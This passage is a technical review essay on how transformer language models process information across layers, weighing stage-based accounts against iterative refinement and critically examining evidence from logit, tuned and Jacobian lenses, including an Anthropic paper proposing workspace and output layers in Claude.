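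*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) compared a GPT-2 XL model that had learned conflicting facts with one that hadn't. The entropy of their predictions, measured with the logit lens, fell together through the middle layers and diverged only at layer 40 of 48. The paper suggests that the model commits to an answer early and that the conflict arises only in the last layers. But low entropy at layer 30 doesn't show that the model has committed to an answer. If the conflict does first matter at layer 40, the last layers are still selecting between facts.

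### What the classification can't detect

Halawi and colleagues traced the change of answer mainly to attention heads, which a count of prediction and suppression neurons does not include. The count also omits many neurons, because the neurons are identified by their effect on output tokens and a late neuron that does something else is left unclassified.

Some neurons, for example, control attention. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that make an attention head in a later layer focus on the first token of the text. Attending to that token has little effect on the stream, so these neurons effectively switch the head off. The researchers found them by comparing each neuron's output vector with the directions that determine where the head attends. The vector's skew and kurtosis over the vocabulary wouldn't have revealed them. Other neurons could supply information that attention carries to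 later positions. We can rule this out only in the last layer, because no attention step follows it.

The classification can also miss neurons in early layers that relate to particular words. In a quick look at layer 4 of OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons with the embedding matrix, which OLMo keeps separate from the unembedding. One neuron was active on "Thailand", and its output vector pointed toward "Thailand", "Buddha" and "Buddhist". Several others behaved similarly for other countries. Part of the rise in prediction neurons after the midpoint could therefore come from the choice of matrix.

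A neuron with high kurtosis may still represent content. Avrahamy and colleagues looked at neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier work had tied to single concepts. Removing these neurons makes a model worse at producing knowledge about the concept. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. A neuron that promotes a group of related words may be helping to choose the next token or supplying facts about a subject, and its output weights can look much the same in both cases.

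## Distinct stages or gradual refinement

Prediction neurons become more common after a model's midpoint, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. These trends suggest that the model works in stages, but don't establish it. If the share of prediction neurons rose by one percentage point per layer through all 30 layers of a model, the last layers would be very different from the first, but any boundary between stages would be arbitrary.

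A trend across layers is not enough to show that a model has distinct stages. The layers in each stage have to perform an operation that other layers mostly don't, such as joining the pieces of a word. The operations have to come in a consistent order, and the transitions between stages have to be short compared with the stages themselves. The pattern also has to hold across different inputs and models.

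### The four-stage hypothesis

The idea that transformer layers perform different functions in order of depth predates today's large models. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that information about parts of speech was available in lower layers of BERT than information about which phrases refer to the same thing. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compared transformers trained on different tasks. In models that predicted the next token, information about the input faded with depth while information about the next token built up. In models that filled in masked words, the identity of the input token faded and then returned near the top, so what the last layers do depends on the training task. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described early neurons that respond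 to words made of several tokens and late neurons that turn words back into tokens.

Lad and colleagues combined observations like these with their own experiments to propose four stages.

| Stage | Proposed operation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighboring tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins predictions, and early attention favors nearby tokens |
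| Feature engineering | Builds features of the meaning from context | Probes for word meaning do best in middle layers, where the logit lens still gives uncertain predictions |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and the logit lens approaches the final output |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that are no longer needed and adjusts the final probabilities | Suppression neurons become common, and MLPs write their longest vectors |

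The evidence for a distinct operation is strongest for detokenization. Lad and colleagues gave models 16-token inputs, some of which ended in a four-token word such as "circumnavigate". In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 moved information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token, which attended most strongly to the word's first token. The head didn't do this on the other inputs.

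Patching shows what an attention head causes, which can't be determined from attention patterns alone. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) used patching on Llama2-7B and traced the detokenization of English words to layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of the word, moving it from piece to piece if necessary, and the MLP then combines it with the embedding of the last piece. Earlier work had mostly placed this process in the early to middle layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes word-level detokenization as a core process in language models.

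For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Because the entropy of the logit lens's predictions stayed high until the middle layers, they concluded that the features were present but not yet used for prediction. High entropy could also mean that the logit lens can't decode those layers, which is a known problem with it. The later fall in accuracy is easier to interpret, because the probe used the vector at "bank" itself. The top layers have to predict the next word from that position, and the meaning of "bank" may become harder to decode as they do so.

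The most direct evidence for transitions between stages comes from measuring how similar different layers' representations are. In several models, neighboring layers formed blocks, with layers more similar to others in their own block than to those outside it. Distinct stages should produce this pattern, although the measure doesn't show what operation each block performs. Other signs change more gradually. For example, attention becomes less local and prediction neurons build up over many layers.

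Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages approximate and say that several stages may occur within one layer. They also note that the patterns are aggregate trends and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The evidence that the stages generalize is therefore stronger across models, of which they tested 16, than across inputs.

### Stages defined by attention

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers without using output words. It proposes three phases: mixing up to about 20% relative depth, compression from 20% to 85%, and refinement after that. In the first phase, attention spreads widely over the text. The second begins when the vector at the first token, usually a special marker for the start of the text, suddenly grows to a thousand or more times its usual length. Many attention heads then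 attend mostly to that token, which effectively switches them off. In the last phase, the vectors return to similar lengths and attention shifts to nearby tokens.

The start of the second phase is unusually well defined. In Pythia 410M, it came at layer 5 regardless of the input. Its cause is also known, because removing the first layer's MLP contribution at the first token of LLaMA3 8B kept that token's vector near normal length and stopped the attention heads from focusing on it.

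It is less clear that the middle layers compress what the text says. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure compression by the entropy of a matrix with one row per token, and a single very long row is enough to lower that entropy. For example, four tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other give an entropy of 2 bits. If the first vector grows to length 100, the entropy falls to about 0.004 bits, even though the other three vectors haven't changed.

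The compression phase may also be optional. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports no clear compression in models with gated attention, which can scale down what a head adds. Presumably these models can switch heads off without a long first vector.

The two schemes don't line up well, either. In the four-stage account, prediction begins around the midpoint, well inside the compression phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report that performance on generation tasks improves mostly in the second half of that phase. Their boundary at 85% therefore marks a change in attention and vector lengths that comes long after predictions have started to improve. Anthropic's division of Claude into three bands is a further proposal, based on another kind of measurement.

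### Iterative inference

The main alternative to stages is iterative inference, the hypothesis that every layer nudges the same running prediction toward lower loss. Researchers first proposed it for image classifiers with residual connections. If a layer adds a small vector u to the stream h, the loss L changes by roughly the dot product of u with the gradient g:

L(h + u) ≈ L(h) + g · u

The hypothesis therefore predicts that layers tend to write vectors that point against the gradient. In the toy model used for the logit lens, the stream at the middle layer is (1, 2). If the right token is "Paris", the loss there is 3.47 bits and the gradient is (−2.27, 2.27). Based on this gradient, a layer that adds (0.3, −0.1) should lower the loss by about 0.91 bits. The actual drop is 0.85 bits.

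The logit lens loss here comes from applying the unembedding directly to the middle layer. Measuring the loss after the remaining layers have run can give the opposite answer. Suppose a layer adds (0, 1), strengthening "France" so that a later layer can use it to look up the capital. The logit lens loss on "Paris" rises from 3.47 to 5.98 bits, but the final loss may still fall because the later layer now finds the capital more reliably.

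Training adjusts every layer to lower the final loss. If iterative inference means only that layers lower the loss on average, it follows almost directly from training and is compatible with any number of stages. A stronger version is that each layer improves on the prediction it receives. This is easier to test and sometimes false, since late attention heads can replace a right answer with a wrong one when the prompt contains misleading examples.

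If layers refine a shared prediction, repeating them should help. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains in accuracy from running a block of layers again in models that were never trained for it. Lad and colleagues also saw better benchmark results when they repeated layers at around 80–90% relative depth. Both results favor refinement, at least in the repeated layers. Repeating a layer that joins the pieces of a word would probably help much less.

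*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that neighboring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. For example, one layer might add (0, 2) and the next (0, −1). This is a problem for the idea that contributions simply build on one another, but less of a problem for iterative inference, since many iterative methods overshoot and then correct themselves.

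### Guess, then refine

Gupta and colleagues propose a version of iterative inference in which the model starts with a statistical guess and revises it as context accumulates. They cut off English Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens to find the top guess at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. In early layers, the top guesses were mostly among the ten most common tokens.

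Later layers replaced most of these guesses. In Pythia 6.9B, when the first layer's guess was one of the ten most common tokens, it differed from the final prediction about 80% of the time. Later layers almost always replaced first-layer guesses from outside the thousand most common tokens.

The first layer probably contains some information about what comes next, though perhaps only what the current token suggests, since 20% of the lens's guesses there match the final prediction. If the lens extracted nothing and always gave the same token, it would match only as often as the model ended up predicting that token. The ten most common tokens together make up about a third of final predictions, so one of them would need to account for well over half of that third to match 20% of the time.

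The depth at which a prediction appears varies widely. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's eventual token ranked highest. For factual questions, they included only correct answers. The table gives approximate averages for Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers.

| Token the model eventually produces | Layer at which it first ranks top | Relative depth |
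|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 16% |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 63% |
| One-token answer to a factual question | 15 | 47% |
| First token of a three-token answer | 27 | 84% |
| Second token of a three-token answer | 20 | 63% |
| Third token of a three-token answer | 12 | 38% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions need fewer layers. This makes sense for the later parts of an answer, since "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. They suggest that the first token needs the most layers because the model also has to anticipate the rest of the answer. But names that take several tokens are usually rarer, and that alone might explain the extra layers. Multi-token answers took more layers than one-token answers only when the model answered correctly.

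The early appearance of "the" is harder to interpret because the lens may rank "the" first by default. It would then rank first early whenever it turned out to be right, even if the model's prediction formed much later. The researchers found the same pattern when they recorded the last time a token reached the top rank, but a default that is never replaced would also look settled from the start. A better test would compare passages that end in "the" with passages where "the" ranked first early but turned out wrong, and find the first layer at which a probe can distinguish them.

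The study also had models answer multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D and label the sentiment of sentences as "positive" or "negative". According to the tuned lens, the permitted answers rose to the top of the predictions in the first half of the network, and the later layers chose between them. To check this without relying on the lens, Gupta and colleagues copied the vector at the answer position in a sentiment prompt into the same layer of a multiple-choice prompt. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with a letter. After a transition partway through the network, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

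In three of the models, the tuned lens predicted the depth of this transition well. In Llama3-8B it didn't, partly because the lens ranked "neutral" among the top choices even though it wasn't a permitted answer. The patching result still held in that model, so the transition was real but the lens put it at the wrong depth.

The model seems to select letters over sentiment labels before it determines which answer is right. By the response-dependence criterion, this selection is output preparation, so the order is surprising if output preparation is supposed to follow content. The transition may also be less abrupt than it looks. A model's answer changes only when one set of options overtakes the other, so a slow buildup in the vector can produce a sudden switch in the output.

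### Looped language models

If stages are a general feature of transformers, they should also appear in looped models. These models run the same block of layers several times, so each layer acts at several depths with the same weights.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four of these models, mainly on math word problems. They measured how widely each layer spread its attention, on a scale from 0 (all attention on a single token) to 1 (equal attention to all available tokens). They also trained probes to answer multiple-choice science questions from each layer and applied the logit lens to the same questions.

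In most of the looped models, the stages of an ordinary network recurred within every loop. Ouro, which was trained to loop from the start, developed an attention pattern much like that of the Llama models. Parcae resembled an ordinary model with the same architecture and size. Probes generally did best in the middle of a block, and the logit lens improved toward the end. Since Ouro and Parcae developed their patterns independently, the stages probably aren't a chance result of one training run.

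Ouro also shows that output preparation can be reversed. It has no separate closing layers, so its looped block has to produce the output. In later loops, the logit lens's accuracy fell at the start of the block and rose again by the end. The early layers were apparently taking the stream out of output format so that the block could process it again. If a model ran such a block four times, output preparation would peak at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% relative depth, so it would have no single starting depth.

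Other looped models divide the work differently. Researchers converted an ordinary Llama model into one of the four by making only its middle layers repeat. The layers before and after the loop kept the first and last stages, and the repeated block cycled through the middle ones. Huginn-0125 didn't match any known ordinary model, perhaps because it normalizes the stream itself at every layer, which prevents very long vectors. Its probe accuracy rose sharply over about the first ten loops, which looks more like gradual refinement of content.

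The stages also depend on the model being stable. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with an adjustable carry-over, the share of the stream kept from one loop to the next. With a carry-over of 0.25, the pattern stayed the same up to 128 loops, although training had used at most 16. With a carry-over of 1, the pattern drifted when the model ran more loops than in training, and predictions got worse.

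### Models that predict from tables

Transformers that don't process language are a harder test of generality. Tabular foundation models receive a table in which some rows have labels, such as whether a bank customer left, and predict the labels of the other rows. They have no next token to predict. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) tested six such models on 49 datasets.

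The study found stages, but had to rename most of them and describe them as overlapping. Early layers convert the input into a form the rest of the network can use, the next layers separate the classes, and the last ones calibrate the prediction. The study also looked for prediction ensembling between class separation and calibration, but it was clear in only two of the six models.

Their definition of prediction ensembling helps locate output preparation. They trained a separate decoder for every layer and compared it with the model's own decoder. Both models had a range of layers where the separate decoders had stopped improving but the model's own decoder was still getting better. The information needed for the answer was already there, and these layers were putting it into the form the output step required. However, the separate decoders are small two-layer networks, so they may do some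 of the remaining work themselves.

The last layer of the tabular models mattered less than Rezaei Balef and colleagues expected based on language models. This may not be a real difference between the two kinds of model, since Belrose and colleagues could delete the last layer of the language model Pythia 6.9B with almost no effect on the loss. However, the tabular models tolerated layer swaps less well than language models do.

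The researchers also trained three small models to compare depth with repetition: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that ran a single layer up to six times. The single layer without looping did clearly worse than the other two. The looped model performed almost identically to the six-layer model with about a fifth of the parameters. At this small scale, six different sets of weights were hardly better than one set reused for up to six steps.

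This supports iterative inference, but it doesn't rule out stages. A layer's input changes with every pass, so some neurons could be active only on raw data and others only once the classes have separated. One layer could therefore perform different operations on different passes.

### Whether both accounts can be right

Lad and colleagues describe a tension between iterative inference and the view that particular components have specialized roles, and say it remains unclear how the two fit together. Rezaei Balef and colleagues call the two views non-competing, which seems right for the moderate versions of both. Iterative inference holds that the stream changes in small steps that reduce the final loss, and the stage hypothesis describes what those steps consist of at different depths. A model can join word pieces in its first layers, gather facts in the middle layers and adjust probabilities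 in the last layers, with each step lowering the final loss.

Distinct stages and gradual refinement conflict only in their extreme versions. If all layers performed the same operation, deleting the first would do no more harm than deleting another, but deleting the first ruins every language model tested. Models also usually tolerate the deletion of a middle layer better than they would if each layer had a job that no other layer could do.

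Combining the accounts still doesn't give a single boundary, because tokens reach the same point at different depths. For a three-token answer such as "New York City", the averages for Pythia 6.9B suggest that "New" would first become the top-ranked token around layer 27, and "City", at a later position, around layer 12. A boundary at layer 20 would therefore typically fall before "New" ranks first and several layers after "City" does.

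Averaging over tokens can also put a boundary at a layer where no token changes. If half the tokens in a text changed abruptly at layer 10 and the other half at layer 26, the average depth of the change would be layer 18. Since averaging can hide sharp transitions too, a smooth curve is weak evidence against distinct stages, and its midpoint is weak evidence of where a stage begins.

Some changes happen at a fixed depth, such as the sudden growth of the first token's vector in Pythia 410M. But that change comes early and affects how attention moves information, so it can't mark the start of output preparation. There could also be a range of layers near the top where nearly every token is in output preparation. Its lower edge would show where the slowest tokens start output preparation, and many others could have started much earlier.

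## The Jacobian lens and the proposed output layers in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, proposes that the output layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin at about 92% of the model's depth. It calls these "motor" layers, and divides the rest of the model into "sensory" layers in roughly the first third and "workspace" layers from about 38% to 92%. The names come from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and people become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many specialized processes can read. The motor layers are compared to the brain's commands for movement because they produce the next token.

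Nearly all the evidence for these three bands comes from one tool, the Jacobian lens, so the case for the boundary depends on what that tool measures.

### How the lens works

A small change to the residual stream at one layer and token position passes through the remaining layers and alters the stream near the top, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that describes this effect, with one number for each pair of an entry at the lower layer and an entry near the top. For example, if raising the first entry at the lower layer by 0.01 raises the first entry near the top by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.005, the first column of the Jacobian is (2, −0.5).

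The team computes these tables by backpropagation, the procedure that also provides gradients in training. It then averages them over every position t, every position t′ from t onward, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each:

J(l) = average of ∂h(late, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

For Sonnet 4.5, "late" means the second-to-last layer by default. Including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier, perhaps because that layer specializes in calibrating the next-token prediction. The method therefore treats the last layer as mostly concerned with output before any search for where the output layers begin.

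To read a vector, the team multiplies it by this average table and then applies the model's normalization and unembedding as usual:

Jacobian lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h(l)))

The result is a score for every token. A token's lens vector at layer l is its row of W_U J(l). The team swapped these vectors when it replaced "France" with "China".

The table corrects for differences in coordinates between layers, but it does not add what later layers usually contribute. In the toy model from the section on the logit lens, the stream was (1, 2) at the middle layer, and later layers added (3, −1). If they add that vector on every input, a small change at the middle layer reaches the top unaltered, so J is the identity and the lens gives "France", whereas the tuned lens gives "Paris". If the middle layer stored its entries in the opposite order and later layers swapped them back, J would swap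 them too, and the lens would still give "France".

### What the model could say and what it is about to say

When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it represents "spider" before it answers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

In this prompt, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to output "8", so a Jacobian from this prompt alone might label the spider direction "8". Suppose that a small push along this direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten prompts, and also raises the score of "8" by 3 in the one prompt about legs. The average effect is 1 for "spider" and only 0.3 for "8". Averaging shrinks effects specific to one prompt and preserves the direction's effect on the word it tends to promote across prompts.

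It also matters that the lens counts effects at later positions. In a sequence of 128 tokens, there are 8,256 ways to pair a position with itself or a later one. Only 128 of these pairs, less than 2%, concern the token the model is about to produce. Effects in these pairs are probably larger, because the stream carries a change directly to later layers at the same position, while attention must carry it to other positions. But a vector can still score well for a word that the model might not say until fifty tokens later. Anthropic explains in a summary for general readers that the lens detects what Claude could talk about if asked, which may differ from what it is saying now.

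One experiment tested this distinction directly. Researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report anything it detected. They also added the lens vector for "lightning" to the stream throughout the user's message. The model said "lightning" only when it reached the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. If the vector had simply made the model more likely to say "lightning," the word would probably have appeared sooner. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials.

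But averaging can't remove vectors that simply push the model toward a particular next token. If a vector makes the model say "edly" next in almost any context, its average effect on "edly" is also large. The lens therefore picks up both words the model could say and words it is about to say.

When the team applied the lens to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the stream down into a large dictionary of directions, some features with sharply peaked lens readings represented concepts and others only promoted a token. One feature's top lens tokens were "limit" and its variants, but it was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to write "limit". To separate the two kinds, the team looked at the text on which each feature was most active and labeled the feature "motor" if the actual next token was among the feature's top ten lens tokens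 more than 10% of the time.

That rule is the closest the paper comes to defining a motor representation. The 10% cutoff is arbitrary, but because the rule applies to directions, it can find both kinds of feature in the same layer.

### Copying a sentence while thinking of fruit

In another experiment, the team told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." The model splits "crookedly" into "cr", "ook" and "edly". At "ook", the next token is almost certain to be "edly", and thinking about fruit doesn't help predict it.

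In earlier layers, the readings at "ook" were words describing the instruction, such as "fruit", "imagine", "thinking" and "focused". Over a range of later layers, "orange" was the top token, with "lemon" sometimes close behind. In the final layers, the top token was "edly".

The same thing happened when the team asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence. The readings went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then to "seven", and finally to the next token. In both versions the model copied the sentence without any visible sign of the other task.

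When the prompt didn't mention the concept, it almost never appeared in the readings, so the lens wasn't detecting it regardless of the prompt. However, mentioning the concept worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it, which weakens the case that the model was deliberately holding a thought in mind. This matters less for the question here, because the middle layers contained information that the next token didn't need, regardless of the cause.

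The token position at which the lens is read also matters. When the model was asked to think about citrus fruits while solving the arithmetic problem, the fruit appeared at the token "ook" and the answer at "on". At positions where one of the two was among the top ten lens tokens, the other was too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. Reading the lens at a single position could therefore easily miss one of the two tasks.

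The switch to "edly" doesn't show that the last layers removed "orange" from the stream. As with the logit lens, "orange" can lose first place just because "edly" has become stronger. In Fedzechkina and colleagues' experiment, the last layer still contained details of an image, and "orange" may well still be present here too.

The lens also measures something slightly different at each depth. Near the top, few attention steps remain to carry "orange" to later positions, so almost the whole average comes from effects on the next token. The lens's output should therefore shift toward "edly" even if the activations still represent "orange".

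The team also built a version of the lens that uses only future positions. It gave broadly similar results in tests of finding intermediate concepts. Applying it to the copying example at every layer would help show whether "orange" fades near the top or is just outranked by the next token.

Information about the text can also be part of preparing a reply. In one prompt, a user wrote "all my pain is gone" after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At the word "is", at 58% relative depth, the lens gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a dose of 1,000 mg, it gave "safely" and "safe". On an earlier version of the model, from before it was trained as an assistant, the lens gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, though that version went on to write a similar reply. The danger is a fact about the situation, but the trained model seems to extract it early because it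 will have to respond. By the definitions used here, this is content representation, since the warning concerns much more than the next token.

### Five measures of the bands

The team used five measures to divide the layers, all derived from the lens.

For the first analysis, the team calculated how similar the tokens' lens vectors were to one another within each layer, then compared these patterns between layers using centered kernel alignment. Two layers match well if, for example, "dog" is close to "cat" and far from "Paris" in both, even if the vectors point in different directions. The layers formed an early block, a long middle block and a small late one.

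The second is next-token accuracy, the share of positions where one of the top few lens tokens matches the model's top prediction. The third is the excess kurtosis of the lens scores at a single position, which is the kurtosis minus 3, so a normal distribution has a value of zero.

The fourth measure, persistence, is how often the top lens token is still on top a few positions later, compared with how often this happens when the positions are shuffled. A topic can last for a paragraph, while the next token changes almost constantly. The fifth measure is the share of the stream's dimensions needed to account for most of the variation among lens vectors. A low share means that the vectors for many tokens are crowded into a small part of the space.

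| Measure | First third | About 38% to 92% | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between layers | Early block | Long middle block | Small late block |
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | Higher | Falls |
| Persistence | Near chance | High | Falls back toward chance |
| Dimensionality | Low | Much higher | Rises again, by less |

All five change at around the same depths, but they aren't independent pieces of evidence, because each depends on the same averaged tables. A flaw in those tables could affect all five.

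Several of the changes at the top are also unavoidable. As the lens approaches the late layer it is aimed at, J(l) approaches the identity, and the lens becomes an ordinary reading of the next-token prediction. Accuracy must then be high, and the lens vectors must spread out as much as the rows of the unembedding do. Persistence must fall, because neighboring positions rarely have the same next token. The measures can show how far below the top these changes begin and how quickly they happen.

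The kurtosis results are less predictable. Dehaene and colleagues find the high values in the middle layers intriguing, because a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols should have a few strong activations and many weak ones. But high kurtosis doesn't necessarily indicate abstract content, since features that simply promote a token have it too.

Persistence comes closest to separating content from the next token, though it works less well on some kinds of text. The team gave the model comma-separated lists of words. After "shark", the lens already gave "whale", "fish" and "ocean", and a few items into a list of animals, the readings included nearly the whole family, even animals that hadn't appeared yet. The team concludes that the model was representing the category. But after a comma in a list of animals, the next word is probably an animal, so these readings could also be candidates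 for the next token.

Lists of unrelated words avoid this problem. At each comma, about six of the words the model had already read were present when the team pooled all the workspace layers, but only one or two were present at a single layer. A random list gives the model no reason to repeat a word, so these words are more likely to be traces of content.

### How sharp the boundary at 92% is

The paper reports results for 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100 by relative depth, so adjacent layers are about four percentage points apart. Only two of the reported layers are above 92%, at about 96% and 100%, and these two make up the motor band in the published results.

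A gradual transition between 92% and 96% would look like a single jump. The team acknowledges that skipping layers exaggerates the sharpness, and that in some models the transitions are more gradual or contain smaller blocks. It also calls its choice of the late boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and says it has no principled definition of what makes a representation belong to the workspace rather than the motor layers.

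Next-token predictions also appear in the workspace. Their accuracy rises slowly through the middle band, then jumps. When the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports or animals, and then name it, the lens's ranking of ten possible answers usually resembled their ranking in the model's output. The resemblance grew toward the end of the workspace, so the model seems to approach its answer well before 92% depth.

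The experiment with croissants and the Louvre supports the same conclusion. The team removed the "France" direction from the "later layers", those from 75% to 92% of the model's depth, which are all inside the workspace. The team considers the resulting drop in "France" answers consistent with those layers representing an intention to output the word.

If so, output preparation starts by 75% depth, at least for some answers. But a simpler explanation is that removing a word's lens vector from the stream lowers the word's score directly, because by this depth the vector points in much the same direction as the word's row of the unembedding. That would happen even if these layers had no special role in choosing an output.

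An arithmetic example suggests that content and output preparation overlap. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. The lens first ranked 21 highest at around 71% relative depth, then 42 at around 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers. To check that the model used these numbers, the team changed them one at a time with vectors averaged from activations on many similar problems. Changing 21 altered the answer only at around 71% depth, changing 42 only at around 79%, and changing 49 only near the end.

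At 79% depth, Opus 4.5 still had to do an addition, while Sonnet 4.5 may already have been preparing to name a country. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but there is no clear reason to expect one boundary to fit both. A model solving a longer problem might need its intermediate results even later.

The weights of Sonnet 4.5 also change gradually from layer to layer through the workspace. The team identified the neurons whose input or output weights most resembled directions that the lens can read. Neurons tended to read these directions most in the early workspace and write to them most in the late workspace. The team links the late writing to preparing a response, which again places some output preparation before the proposed output layers.

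The lower boundary, at 38%, is uncertain for a different reason. The lens finds almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the model, but the team doesn't know whether those layers lack such content or the lens can't read it. Early layers are far from the lens's target layer, so an average derivative may poorly describe what happens in between. An experiment with ambiguous inputs also found a change at around 38%, and its main measurement didn't rely on the lens. No comparable test supports the boundary at 92%.

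### Whether the lens selects for influence

The team found further evidence that the middle layers are special by measuring how strongly each layer's MLP amplified lens vectors compared with random directions. In the first third of the model, the MLPs amplified both about equally. In the workspace, they amplified lens vectors up to roughly ten times as much as random directions, and the difference shrank again in the final layers. Some attention heads were also unusually good at copying lens vectors from one position to another.

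Patrick Butlin and three coauthors, in a commentary published alongside that of Dehaene and colleagues, point out that the method may partly guarantee this result. The lens finds directions by their effect on the model's output. A direction in a middle layer can affect the output only through the layers above it, so the search will favor directions that those layers amplify. The unusually large effects of lens vectors would then reflect the search method more than a workspace.

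The team compared how the attention heads handled the lens vectors with how they handled a rotated copy of the whole set. The rotation kept the angles between the vectors but removed their connection to the model's weights, so the comparison doesn't address this objection. A better control would be a set of directions whose average effects on the late layers were equally large but spread over many tokens instead of concentrated on one. If the MLPs amplified those directions just as much, the amplification would not be specific to vectors linked to words.

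Selection doesn't explain everything, though. The search should also favor amplified directions in the first third of the model, where even more layers remain, yet the next MLP responds to lens vectors there as it does to random directions. Selection could more easily explain the decline at the top, where a direction has few layers left to pass through. The objection therefore weakens the evidence for the upper boundary more than for the lower one.

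Results that depend on the model's behavior are also harder to attribute to selection. The team removed the 1% of workspace attention heads that were best at copying lens vectors. The model then reported an injected thought in 9% of trials, down from 54%, while removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers caused no such drop. Yet removing the selected heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The selected heads evidently matter much more for some reports than for ordinary prediction.

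Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence from these heads inconclusive because the team selected the heads by their average performance, so each might carry only a fraction of the vectors, or carry them imperfectly. Butlin and colleagues accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, and they don't consider the finding trivial. The method did not guarantee that vectors chosen for their effect on words would also work as premises in the model's reasoning.

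They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, with shared rules for what enters it and shared ways of affecting the rest of the model. The representations used in arithmetic, for example, might have little to do with those used in creative writing. If different representations become available through separate mechanisms, each might have its own depth at which output preparation begins, and the "workspace" band would be the range of layers where many of them happen to overlap.

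### Results from other models

The Anthropic team confirmed its key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping an intermediate concept such as "spider" for another changed the answer as intended in 54% of trials on Haiku and 70% on both Sonnet and Opus. However, all three models come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect their layers.

Nanda's replication used Qwen 3.6 27B, which has public weights. Nanda reports that the core claims held up: the model stores intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and the Jacobian lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. In a new, preliminary result, the lens found Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" when the model read ambiguous sentences, and these seemed to influence how the model processed the sentences.

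Nanda was less convinced by the finer details, including the paper's division of the layers into bands. Nanda thought some of those results may have other explanations or may not generalize to other models. The replication therefore supports the lens and the existence of intermediate content more than it supports a boundary at 92%. Nanda has posted the commentary separately as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*.

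At least one attempt to replicate the results on an older model failed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* examines the claim that the Jacobian lens works better than the logit lens because it corrects for changes of coordinates between layers. GPT-2 isn't well suited to testing this, since the logit lens already gives readable results there and the correction has less to fix. GPT-2 might also be too small or too simply trained to have a workspace. Anthropic's team studied mainly large production models and doesn't know whether smaller ones have a weaker version of the same structure or none.

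Other work on public models is informal. *JLence* rebuilt the method from its description and ran it on a single laptop with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its developer checked the derivatives against the measured effects of small changes to activations, and the two agreed to within 1–2%. That makes a programming error less likely, but a correctly computed lens can still misrepresent what the layers do.

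The *jspace lenses* project has published lenses for five public models, at least one of them fitted on 100 prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller number may not matter much, because the Anthropic team found that even ten prompts gave a useful lens. Researchers can read every layer of public models like these, whereas the published results for Claude cover a sample of 25. They can therefore check whether next-token accuracy jumps near the top or climbs steadily through the layers missing from the Claude results.

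## Why decoding into vocabulary favors output-oriented readings

Reading every layer of a public model would show exactly where next-token accuracy jumps, but not what the jump means. The Jacobian lens, like the logit lens and the tuned lens, describes a vector only by listing tokens. That may make the late layers look like the place where content turns into output, whatever those layers actually do. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

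1. These decoders score a vector only against output tokens.
2. At some layers, a model holds content that no token's score reveals.
3. So when a word becomes readable late in the stack, its content may have been there earlier in another format, and when a word stops being readable, its content may remain.

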